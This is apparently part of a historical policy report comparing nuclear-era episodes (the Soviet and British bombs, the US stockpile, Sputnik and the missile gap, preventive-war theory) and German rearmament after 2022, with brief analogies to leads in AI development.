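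Construction was much slower. In June 1946 the government ordered a plutonium bomb for testing by 1 January 1948, according to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov's *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*. Engineers were to design the bomb while builders were still putting up the laboratories. This was possible because spies had supplied the American designs, which the project's leaders decided to copy as closely as they could. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had described implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its plutonium core with conventional explosives. The new design bureau was also allowed to build without approved plans or cost estimates and to pay the actual cost of the work.

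The test still came twenty months late. Goncharov and his co-authors stress that Soviet scientists had to check the stolen designs with their own calculations and experiments. Espionage also could not supply plutonium, and the first Soviet production reactor started only in June 1948, five months after the bomb had been due. Holloway notes that after the test, the country did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949 or for a third until the end of December. German scientists whom the Soviet Union had brought east after the war also helped. Pavel Oleynikov, a group leader at a Russian nuclear centre, concluded that they accelerated the work but that the Soviet Union could have managed without them, according to The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025).

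The Soviet decision took two weeks, about 1 percent of the time between Hiroshima and the Soviet test. Although the Soviet Union was a dictatorship with a working design to copy and almost no limit on spending, it took four years to build a bomb. The Americans had taken about three years to invent it, counting from the army's takeover of the project in 1942.

### Britain loses access to a shared project

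British scientists had shown in 1940 that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had assumed. By 1942 building one looked too expensive for a country at war, and the government moved the work to the United States. Churchill and Roosevelt signed two secret agreements. Each promised at Quebec in August 1943 not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. They agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides chose to end it.

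Congress did not know these terms when it passed the McMahon Act in August 1946. The act barred Americans from giving nuclear information to any other country, including allies. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), by a British government historian, gives several reasons for the American attitude. A spy scandal in Canada had just exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent. The American armed forces wanted sole control of the weapons, and the US government saw no advantage in helping the country most likely to build the next bomb. In January 1948 the two governments annulled the Quebec Agreement, as Churchill later told the Commons (Hansard), so Britain lost its formal say over American use of the bomb.

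British Prime Minister Clement Attlee told his colleagues in a memorandum of 28 August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". In December his atomic energy committee, known as GEN 75, approved a reactor to make plutonium, more than a year before ministers formally decided to build a bomb. If the government had waited for that decision before ordering the reactor, Britain's 1952 test would probably have been delayed by many months. A government can start the slowest part of a response while it is still debating the rest.

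Five months after the McMahon Act, Attlee's ministers authorised work on atomic weapons, although they knew Britain could not afford it. The North Atlantic alliance was still two years away, and Britain had no American promise of nuclear protection. Britain was balancing against the Soviet Union, but Attlee and his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, also did not want to depend on Washington's goodwill.

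Some ministers also hoped that a British bomb would win back American cooperation. It eventually did, but Congress did not repeal the relevant sections of the McMahon Act until June 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. By then Britain had been without access for almost twelve years. In a partly similar case, foreign governments were shut out of Anthropic's strongest AI models in June 2026.

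### How secrecy removed veto players

Stalin had eliminated his political rivals long before 1945, so secrecy in Moscow mainly removed bureaucratic delays. Soviet officials with a factory to protect or a budget to check could still slow a project down until the decree of August 1945 took that power away.

Attlee's government kept some ministers and Parliament out of the decision to build a bomb. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued in the cabinet committee GEN 75 that Britain could not spare £30 million to £40 million over five years for a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them. An adviser who was present recalled decades later that Bevin had demanded a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In January 1947 Attlee took the weapons decision to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once.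 Its members were Attlee and five other ministers, not including Dalton or Cripps.

Attlee had consulted more widely than Churchill. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* explains that Churchill treated the bomb as the prime minister's business alone and refused to tell even the ministers who ran the armed services. As a result, the King's private secretary knew more about the project in early 1945 than Attlee and nearly all the rest of the War Cabinet.

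Parliament learned on 12 May 1948 that Britain was developing atomic weapons, sixteen months after the decision to do so. A Labour member, George Jeger, asked whether the government was making progress on modern weapons. The defence minister, A. V. Alexander, replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed" (Hansard (1948)). Jeger asked for more detail, and Alexander said that giving it would not be in the public interest. When another member, Emrys Hughes, asked about spending in July 1949, Alexander sent him a copy of the earlier answer.

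The money went through the Ministry of Supply's budget, as a minister confirmed in March 1952. Parliament had voted it without being able to tell what it was for. After the 1952 test, Churchill, back in office, told the Commons he was "rather astonished" that well over £100 million had been spent on the project without Parliament's knowledge (Hansard). Five days later the Conservative Herbert Williams objected that any member could have found a figure of exactly £100 million in the ministry's current estimates (Hansard). Both may have been right, since Williams was referring to that year's estimates while Churchill was talking about the whole period.

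Leaving out Dalton and Cripps and not consulting Parliament probably saved little time. Tsebelis's theory implies that excluding the two ministers could widen the range of acceptable decisions, but they had already lost the argument in October. Parliament would probably have agreed. Labour had a majority of 146, and Churchill, then leader of the opposition, had told the Commons in November 1945 that he took it as settled that Britain should make atomic bombs. Nobody challenged him. Parliament could also act quickly, as it had in 1940, when it openly passed a far more intrusive law in an afternoon.

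Secrecy also slowed the work. William Penney, the physicist the government wanted to lead the project, did not hear of the decision until May 1947 and began assembling a team in June, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. That delay was probably longer than a debate would have taken. Secrecy did not hide the programme from the Soviet Union either, because Fuchs, who had come back from Los Alamos to work on it, was still a Soviet agent.

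Secrecy did spare ministers from defending the cost. Voters in the 1950 and 1951 general elections could not weigh the price of the bomb against housing or conventional forces. Defenders could answer that elected ministers had made the decision, and a Labour member, Norman Smith, said that the way the spending was presented had served the public interest. But the practice outlived the emergency, and it was convenient for the next government too. When Hughes asked for more parliamentary control in 1952, Churchill said that he was content to follow the previous government's precedent, although he had just criticised it.

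### A monopoly with few bombs

The United States had far fewer nuclear weapons than most people assumed. The table compares the official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* with unofficial figures in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

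| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, NRDC count | Total yield, official (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The two series differ by a factor of more than two in some years, but both show that the stockpile was tiny until 1947 and then grew fast.

After the war, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, struggled to hold its production system together. Technical problems threatened to close part of the plutonium works at Hanford. When President Truman learned the real state of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", as someone in the room recalled, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Military planners thought it would take about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but they had only a few and lacked enough trained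 teams to assemble them.

Aircraft were scarce as well. Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the number of bombers able to carry atomic weapons at 30 to 35 from 1946 to mid-1948, all in one group in New Mexico. Battle gives only 22 for 1947. The bombers had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could ready two a day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack. No crew hit its target, and the typical miss over 303 runs was about 10,000 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

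Some of the scarcity came from political choices. Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands in peacetime, so the Air Force could not train properly with them. Very few officials knew how many bombs there were, so planners could not match targets to the number available.

### Soviet divisions and the Berlin blockade

The Soviet Union could not bomb American cities, but it could threaten Western Europe. Avey reports that it had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe in 1949 and another 135 to 140 at home. The British thought the western powers could muster about ten. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper stating that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but Avey judges that Western Europe was indefensible even against the Soviets' actual strength.

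Atomic bombs did not cancel this advantage. In May 1949 a committee of the American military chiefs reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The war plan that followed assumed that the Allies would lose most of continental Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1943 and 1944. Stalin probably knew the outline of such plans from his spies.

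Stalin was still cautious. While his scientists worked on a bomb, he withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, dropped a demand for control of the Turkish Straits and told communists in France and Italy to work within coalition governments. But Holloway describes his negotiating policy as one of "tenacity and steadfastness", in which he refused concessions so as not to look frightened of the bomb. American diplomats who had hoped the monopoly would make him more pliable at the London conference of September 1945 found him stubborn.

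On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the last rail and water routes to the western half of Berlin to stop the Americans, British and French from creating a West German state. The American nuclear monopoly had not prevented the blockade. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The western powers supplied the city by air. Stalin's forces could have jammed the radars that guided the aircraft, but he let the flights continue, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of the West German state.

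Avey attributes part of this restraint to fear of American atomic bombs. He concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an American atomic attack when making decisions about Berlin, so he infers this fear from their general views and behaviour. An ordinary fear of war with the United States would explain much of the same behaviour. In either case, the monopoly helped the Americans hold a position but did not let them dictate terms elsewhere.

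### The failure of international control

The United States also offered conditionally to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's appointed representative, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. Once the system was working, the Americans would hand over their bombs. No great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a country that broke the rules.

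Moscow proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and settle the controls afterwards. The Americans would have had to disarm with no way to check what was happening in Soviet laboratories. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make them after giving them up. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. By May 1948 one speaker in the House of Commons thought it "almost inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors on its territory (Hansard).

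Historians, including Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko in a book that Times Higher Education reviewed in 2009, still ask whether there was ever a serious chance of agreement. The dates suggest that the chance was small. Stalin had started his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, which would have ended the programme when it had achieved the least. American officials meanwhile used the talks to argue that a British nuclear plant would be incompatible with international control, but Attlee rejected the argument.

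### Shortage, Soviet armies or restraint?

Up to 1948, the shortage of usable weapons is enough to explain why the United States did not try to dominate the Soviet Union. With thirteen unassembled bombs and about thirty aircraft, it could not have carried out a nuclear threat. By 1949 it had 170 bombs and better aircraft, so the shortage explains less of its restraint and the Soviet armies explain more. Because of those armies, any attack on the Soviet Union would have put Western Europe at risk, and American planners did not expect bombing alone to win.

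The role of restraint is harder to judge. Truman issued no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union, and his government never adopted the preventive war that some Americans proposed. But he never had a force that could have won such a war quickly, so he never had to decide against a war he could have won quickly. The Korean War is a partial test of his restraint. When China, which had no atomic bomb, entered the war in late 1950, the United States had 299. According to Holloway, Truman did not seriously consider using the bomb even then. But officials also had practical reasons not to use it, since they could find few good targets in Korea, their allies were strongly opposed, and the Soviet Union had some bombs of its own by then.

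Restraint and shortage are also hard to separate, since the Americans lacked the means to dominate in those years partly because their leaders had not made domination a priority. A government set on domination would have kept the wartime scientists together and raised production in 1945, but Truman had been president for almost two years before he learned how few bombs he had.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

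American leaders also believed that they had more time than they did. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and Truman thought that it never would, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Intelligence analysts came closer, estimating in July 1948 that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. A later CIA study found that analysts were still circulating this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found that they repeated the 1953 date after the test, three days before Truman announced it on 23 September.

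The most probable date given for a first Soviet bomb was almost four years too late, and the earliest possible date was about ten months too late. Groves knew how much industry a bomb required and doubted that the Soviet economy could provide it. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* records that the analysts relied partly on geologists' advice and had heard that slow progress was worrying the Soviet leadership in mid-1947. That report may well have been accurate, since the project was behind schedule, but the analysts did not know that the schedule called for a bomb by January 1948. Burr adds that they overlooked secret reports from eastern Germany about the production of purified calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal.

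The CIA's analysts had warned that their long-range production figures were "at best educated guesswork", but this did not help readers who remembered only the date. A state that overestimates how long its advantage will last has less reason to exploit it quickly or to bargain it away.

### If the advantage had grown every month

The Soviet Union had time to spend four years building a bomb because the American advantage was slow to become usable. If usable bombs, with the crews and aircraft to deliver them, had doubled every four months from the two of 1945 (the illustrative rate used earlier for a fast leader), the United States would have passed the planners' figure of 400 in early 1948, about eighteen months before the Soviet test and more than four years before the British one. A Soviet decision on the day of Hiroshima would have shortened that eighteen-month gap by only two weeks.

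The real stockpile came close to such a pace late in the period. It grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to 170 in 1949, doubling about every six and a half months. If it had grown that fast from the beginning, it would have reached 400 bombs in September 1949, within weeks of the first Soviet test. Stalin seems to have thought the margin was narrow. He remarked after the test that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, the Soviet Union might have had one "tested" on it.

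More bombs alone would not have been decisive, since the 1949 committee doubted that destroying seventy cities would be enough. But a visibly growing force would have changed Stalin's choices. Waiting quietly for his own bomb made sense only while the Americans could not use theirs decisively. If they had been months away from being able to, he would have had more reason either to make concessions or to seize Western Europe while his armies still could, much as Japan attacked in 1941 before the new American ships arrived.

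Coming second is also an unusually small disadvantage with nuclear weapons. A state does not need to match its rival's arsenal, because a few bombs that can reach the rival's cities may be enough to deter it. The Soviet Union therefore had a fixed goal, though it took several more years to build aircraft and missiles that could threaten the United States. It is not clear that AI has such a threshold. A state that needs AI to protect its computer networks from a rival's AI may have to keep improving for as long as the rival does. Whoever leads in AI could also use that lead sooner. Hanford had to make fresh plutonium for every bomb, whereas a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run more copies as soon as it has the chips and electricity.

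## American responses to the Soviet bomb in 1949 and Sputnik in 1957

The United States had to respond to a rival's gain when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and again when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. After the 1949 test, Congress took thirteen months to pass a large increase in defence funding, and did so only after the Korean War had begun. Within eleven months of Sputnik, the United States had set up a military research agency and passed laws founding a civilian space agency and funding science education. But the alarm of 1957 also led American officials to prepare for hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist.

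### Finding a secret test

The Soviet government kept its test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own nuclear work, according to Burr (2009). It did not know that the US Air Force was already looking for radioactive debris in the air. Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had assigned that job in September 1947, and sampling flights had become routine by the spring of 1949.

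On 3 September, five days after the test, a weather aircraft carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska. Technicians ran a Geiger counter over the filters and found radioactive traces. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the system's previous 111 alerts, so the air force checked this one by sending up more flights and having laboratories analyse the samples. The Americans also told the British, who sent aircraft into the same air mass as it passed north of Scotland. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and could have missed the evidence.

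The CIA's director first reported to President Truman about a possible Soviet test on 9 September, according to the History News Network. On 20 September a panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, backed the air force's conclusion that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August. Truman told the public three days later, partly to speak before Moscow could boast about the bomb.

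Some American officials did not believe that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, suggested that a Soviet laboratory had had an accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Truman's statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, referred to "an atomic explosion" and avoided the word "bomb". In January 1953, days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter that he was still not convinced the Soviet Union had a bomb.

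Twenty-five days is a short recognition lag for a secret event, and the Americans managed it because they had started preparing two years earlier. CIA analysts still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Without the flights, Washington might have kept planning around that date for months or years.

### Thirteen months from the test to the money

The table shows the number of days since the Soviet test. The dates from January 1950 onwards come from the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services.

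| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | 0 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb |
| 3 September | 5 | An American aircraft collects debris |
| 23 September | 25 | Truman announces the explosion |
| 31 January 1950 | 155 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of strategy |
| 7 April | 221 | The review, later known as NSC-68, goes to Truman |
| 25 June | 300 | North Korea invades South Korea |
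| 24 July | 329 | Truman asks Congress for an extra $10.5 billion for defence |
| 27 September | 394 | He signs the first large increase |
| 6 January 1951 | 495 | He signs another, which takes the year's total to $43.0 billion |

#### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build one. The service chiefs wanted research to begin at once. Truman referred the question to Johnson, to Secretary of State Dean Acheson and to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 they advised him to have the commission find out whether such a weapon was feasible. He agreed and announced the decision the same day.

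Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb 130 days after he announced the Soviet explosion. A quicker decision might not have produced the bomb much sooner, because American physicists had no workable design until early 1951. They exploded their first full-scale device on 1 November 1952, 33 months after the order.

#### NSC-68

On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman sent Acheson and Johnson a secret letter asking them to reassess American policy in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's planning staff, chaired a small group from their two departments that spent six weeks on the study. The group's military members began with optimistic assumptions, chosen to fit the existing defence budget ceiling of about $13 billion a year, but Nitze's staff persuaded them to drop these assumptions.

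The group's report became known as NSC-68, after the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. Some writers date it to 14 April, the date on a cover page, according to Air Force Magazine's *NSC-68* (2004). The group warned that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to devastate Britain and hit vital parts of North America, and recommended a rapid build-up before then. They did not include a cost for the build-up, but privately discussed raising the defence budget to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

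Johnson had built his reputation on cutting defence spending. When the group met him on 22 March to explain its conclusions, he had not read the two-page summary. He banged the table, refused to listen and accused the State Department of having already written a press release announcing his agreement. The meeting lasted fourteen minutes. Truman was outraged and told the group to carry on. Johnson later endorsed the report because his own military advisers supported it.

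Truman sent NSC 68 to the National Security Council for cost estimates on 12 April 1950 without approving it, saying that he would not "buy a pig in a poke". The committee assigned the work set itself a deadline of 1 August. On 4 May, Truman told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller than the current one.

Truman had some grounds for waiting. Officials at the Bureau of the Budget, which had persuaded him to set the $13 billion ceiling, argued that Nitze's group exaggerated Soviet strength. They pointed out that the United States still led in bombers, warships and nuclear weapons, and that communism was spreading in poor countries largely because of landlessness and inequality, which more American divisions would not fix.

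#### Korea

In January 1950 Truman asked Congress for $13.1 billion for defence in the fiscal year starting that July. In late April Johnson asked for another $350 million, an increase of less than 3 percent. Congress was more willing to spend than the president was. The House added slightly more than Johnson had requested, and in June a Senate subcommittee recommended a total of almost $15.6 billion. The main obstacle to a larger response that spring was Truman, rather than the number of veto players.

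The North Korean invasion changed Truman's mind within weeks. He asked for $10.5 billion on 24 July, another $1.2 billion eleven days later and $16.8 billion on 1 December, after China had entered the war. Congress took about two months to act on the first two requests and five weeks to act on the third. The year's defence appropriations came to $43.0 billion, more than three times what he had requested in January. He also approved the conclusions of NSC-68 that autumn. *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, also dates the approval to after the war began.

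Acheson later doubted that a large expansion would have happened "had not the Russians been stupid enough" to instigate the attack. Truman's budget plans support his view, since on 1 June Johnson's ceilings for the following year were still below the current year's request. But the Soviet bomb may have helped cause the war that ended the American delay. Burr argues that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade, though Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China in 1949.

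Much of the new money had little to do with Korea. In his budget letter of 30 April 1951 (Truman Library 1951), Truman asked for $60.7 billion for the next fiscal year and explained that most of the effort would go into preparing for a possible general war. NSC-68 had not raised the budget by itself, but it mattered because, when the money came, officials already had an argument for a much broader build-up and had started to work out the forces it would need.

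The letter also shows how far spending lagged behind funding decisions. Congress had approved, or Truman had requested, $47.6 billion for fiscal 1951, but he expected the Pentagon to spend only $19.4 billion of it that year. Troop numbers rose faster, more than doubling in ten months, because calling up reservists takes less time than building aircraft. Defence spending rose from 6.9 percent of national output in fiscal 1951 to a peak of 13.8 percent in fiscal 1953, about four years after the Soviet test.

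### Sputnik and eleven months of new institutions

The Soviet Union announced the launch of Sputnik, and radio amateurs around the world could pick up the satellite's signal, whereas the United States had needed filters to detect the 1949 bomb test. A month later a second Sputnik carried a dog, Laika, into orbit. According to American Heritage, people joked that Americans who reached the far side of the moon would find Russians there. In December an American rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad in front of the press.

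Sputnik surprised President Eisenhower much less than it surprised the public. Ryan and Keeley note in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that before the launch the CIA had published two estimates of when the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite. Andrew Goodpaster, an aide, recalled that Eisenhower had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more, mainly because a rocket able to launch one could also carry a warhead to America. In September 1955 Eisenhower had given the highest national priority to building an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), so the most important American response to Soviet missiles began two years before Sputnik. This is close to the negative recognition lag that Friedman thought forecasters were too unreliable to achieve.

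Sputnik also led to three new measures.

| Measure | Date | Days after Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 7 February 1958 | 126 |
| Eisenhower signs the act founding the space agency NASA | 29 July 1958 | 298 |
| Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 333 |

The secretary of defense could create ARPA by directive. NASA needed a law, but it was able to open on 1 October 1958 because it took over the laboratories and roughly 8,000 staff of an aeronautics committee dating from 1915. The education act provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Disputes over racial segregation, church schools and federal control had defeated broader proposals for school aid, but after Sputnik, supporters could present this act as a defence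 measure.

The new agencies and the education act cost far less than the rearmament of 1950. Eisenhower was as reluctant as Truman to approve a much larger sum. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel he had appointed, recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, much of it on fallout shelters. He rejected most of the extra spending. The two episodes suggest that a surprise can quickly produce cheap measures that build on existing staff or old proposals, but that tripling a defence budget takes something closer to a war.

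### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. American intelligence estimates, secret at the time, supported this belief. The table's first three figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the last comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

| Date | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
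| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers expected in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service |
| Later count | 4 missiles deployed |

The figures are not strictly comparable because, according to a longer internal CIA history (1975), analysts switched around the end of 1959 from emphasising missiles to counting launchers, and one launcher could fire more than one missile. But differences in counting cannot explain errors this large. The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high.

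The analysts knew a good deal about the missile because they could monitor Soviet test flights, but they knew almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union was building or where it was putting them. American spies and aircraft could not watch such a large country, so the analysts decided that a lack of evidence did not prove a lack of missiles. They projected a large, steady build-up because they thought that the Soviet Union was capable of one and that ICBMs were very valuable to its strategy. The analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one.

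CIA analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but American defence planners needed them. Once the 1957 figure was in circulation, the analysts meant to revise it gradually, and they took almost four years to reach a roughly correct one. Air force intelligence usually argued for higher numbers and the army often for lower ones, but this disagreement did not correct the error.

Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. The United States recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960, and by the following summer its satellites had photographed many of the places where Soviet missiles were likely to be. In the resulting estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), analysts now believed that Soviet leaders had deliberately cultivated an image of great ICBM strength, while most of their missiles could reach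 only Europe and other nearby regions. The air force's intelligence chief still dissented, putting the Soviet force at about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and forecasting about 250 by mid-1963.

By then the supposed missile gap had affected the 1960 presidential election. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it and consistently misdescribed the trend, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day disputes the common defence that officials kept the facts from Kennedy until he took office. Kennedy's administration sped up missile production, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. That year Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary since the Kennedy administration, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

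A fast response to Sputnik would have been more useful if it had been based on the actual Soviet programme. By refusing to adopt most of the Gaither proposals, Eisenhower avoided spending that the threat did not justify, so his delay now looks sensible, though it seemed complacent in 1958. He could not have been certain of this at the time, and if Soviet leaders had ordered hundreds of missiles, his refusal might have been a serious mistake. The Americans took 25 days to confirm that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but almost four years to establish that it had not built a large missile force. The second task took longer because an intelligence agency can prove that something exists from a few samples, but has to search nearly everywhere it could be to show that it does not.

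### The argument for attacking first

The United States could also have gone to war with the Soviet Union while it was still ahead. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that many American officials feared that nuclear superiority would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew, and that this fear influenced policy more than historians had recognised. It led some to favour preventive war and others a build-up to restore the advantage. He also links American caution in late 1950 to a sense of weakness, and the greater willingness to escalate in Korea by 1953 to the arrival of new forces.

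According to Gentile, a military historian, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but American leaders were often cryptic about it because their country took pride in never striking the first blow. Some were more open in the summer of 1950. In a speech on 25 August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews favoured starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

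#### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states could in principle both do better by agreeing on the division that a war would probably produce. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why they may still fight when one is gaining power quickly. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. Because of this commitment problem, the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has good odds.

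In a simple example, two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods and value the future as much as the present. A war in the first period settles who gets the prize in both. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability p = 0.7, but if it waits, its chance falls by d = 0.4, to 0.3. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. In the second period, the rising state makes a final offer, which the declining state can only accept or answer with war.

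If the declining state fights at once, it can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3

If it keeps the peace, the best it can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period it could expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so its rival need offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.2 = 1.2

The declining state fights, although a deal could leave both sides better off. If the rising state gave up the whole prize now and 0.4 of it later, the declining state would get 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it could expect from war, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But once the rising state was stronger, it would offer only 0.2, leaving the declining state with a total of 1.2, less than it could expect from war.

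With the cost of war written as c, fighting now is better when 2p − c is greater than 1 + (p − d) − c. The costs cancel, which leaves

d > 1 − p

With p at 0.7, a fall of more than 0.3 is enough.

This result depends on the rising state being able to dictate terms later. Powell's own condition for war is stricter because it depends on how much the rising state could credibly promise. In the example, the rising state could expect 0.6 from fighting in the second period, so it could credibly promise to leave its opponent up to 0.4 if their bargaining allowed it. Peace could then be worth 1.4, and war would become unavoidable only if d exceeded 0.5. Powell concludes more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

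In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his and Alexandre Debs's argument that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals could see the investment clearly, the threat of a preventive attack would deter it without war. War becomes possible when rivals are unsure what the state is building. Soviet secrecy created that uncertainty, though the United States also never threatened to attack if the Soviet Union kept building a bomb.

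#### How delay closes the option

In the example, the declining state gains only 0.1 more from fighting than from peace. Each percentage point its chance of winning falls before it attacks lowers its payoff from fighting by 0.02, because the war settles two periods. After a fall of five points, fighting would be no better than peace. If its chance fell steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 over twelve months, it would reach that point in six weeks. Even if the chance fell to 0.1 over the year, the government would have only three months to decide. Both figures overstate the time available, because they assume that the prize keeps its full value while the government deliberates. A government that needs nine months to pass a budget would miss either deadline, and it would face the same difficulty if it planned to sabotage a rival's AI project.

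A long public debate can also warn the other side and so remove the option of attacking first. If Truman had asked Congress to declare war on a country that had not attacked, Stalin would have had weeks to disperse his bombs or send his army west. Truman could have ordered an attack without asking, but he would have had to maintain public support for a long war the country had not chosen.

By the time of the Soviet test in 1949, the United States had already lost its best opportunity to fight for its nuclear monopoly, partly because officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had seen no need to decide sooner.

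Washington also had good reasons, unrelated to delay, to reject a preventive war. Nitze's group considered the idea in NSC-68 and concluded that the United States could not win such a war quickly, that starting one would be morally repugnant, and that its consequences would make a satisfactory international order much harder to build. The first objection has a counterpart in the example. The declining state's chance of winning cannot fall below zero, so d can never exceed p, and d > 1 − p can hold only if p is above one half. Under these assumptions, a state that is more likely to lose than win has no reason to attack, however fast its rival is growing. American planners did not expect bombing alone to win, so they could not count on a better than even chance of victory.

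The build-up that began in 1950 improved those odds, but the Soviet Union was also adding bombs and bombers, and from 1953 it was producing atomic weapons in quantity. Eisenhower asked his advisers more than once whether it was responsible to wait. In January 1955 he approved a national policy statement that rejected preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

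## German rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Within three days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the German government had promised to rearm. Parliament created a €100 billion fund about four months later. Weapons orders did not rise substantially until the summer of 2023, and in late 2026 the defence ministry still could not spend all its money. Germany began this effort after decades of defence cuts and close energy ties with Russia, under a three-party coalition and a constitution that limited government borrowing.

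| Date | Time since the invasion | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2022 | 3 days | Chancellor Olaf Scholz announces the fund |
| June 2022 | about 4 months | Parliament amends the constitution and creates the fund |
| Summer 2023 | about 16 months | Weapons orders start to rise substantially |
| 30 January 2025 | 35 months | Germany has spent €23.6 billion of the fund |
| March 2025 | 37 months | A second amendment exempts most defence spending from the borrowing limit |
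| 27 November 2026 | 57 months | Parliament passes the 2027 budget |

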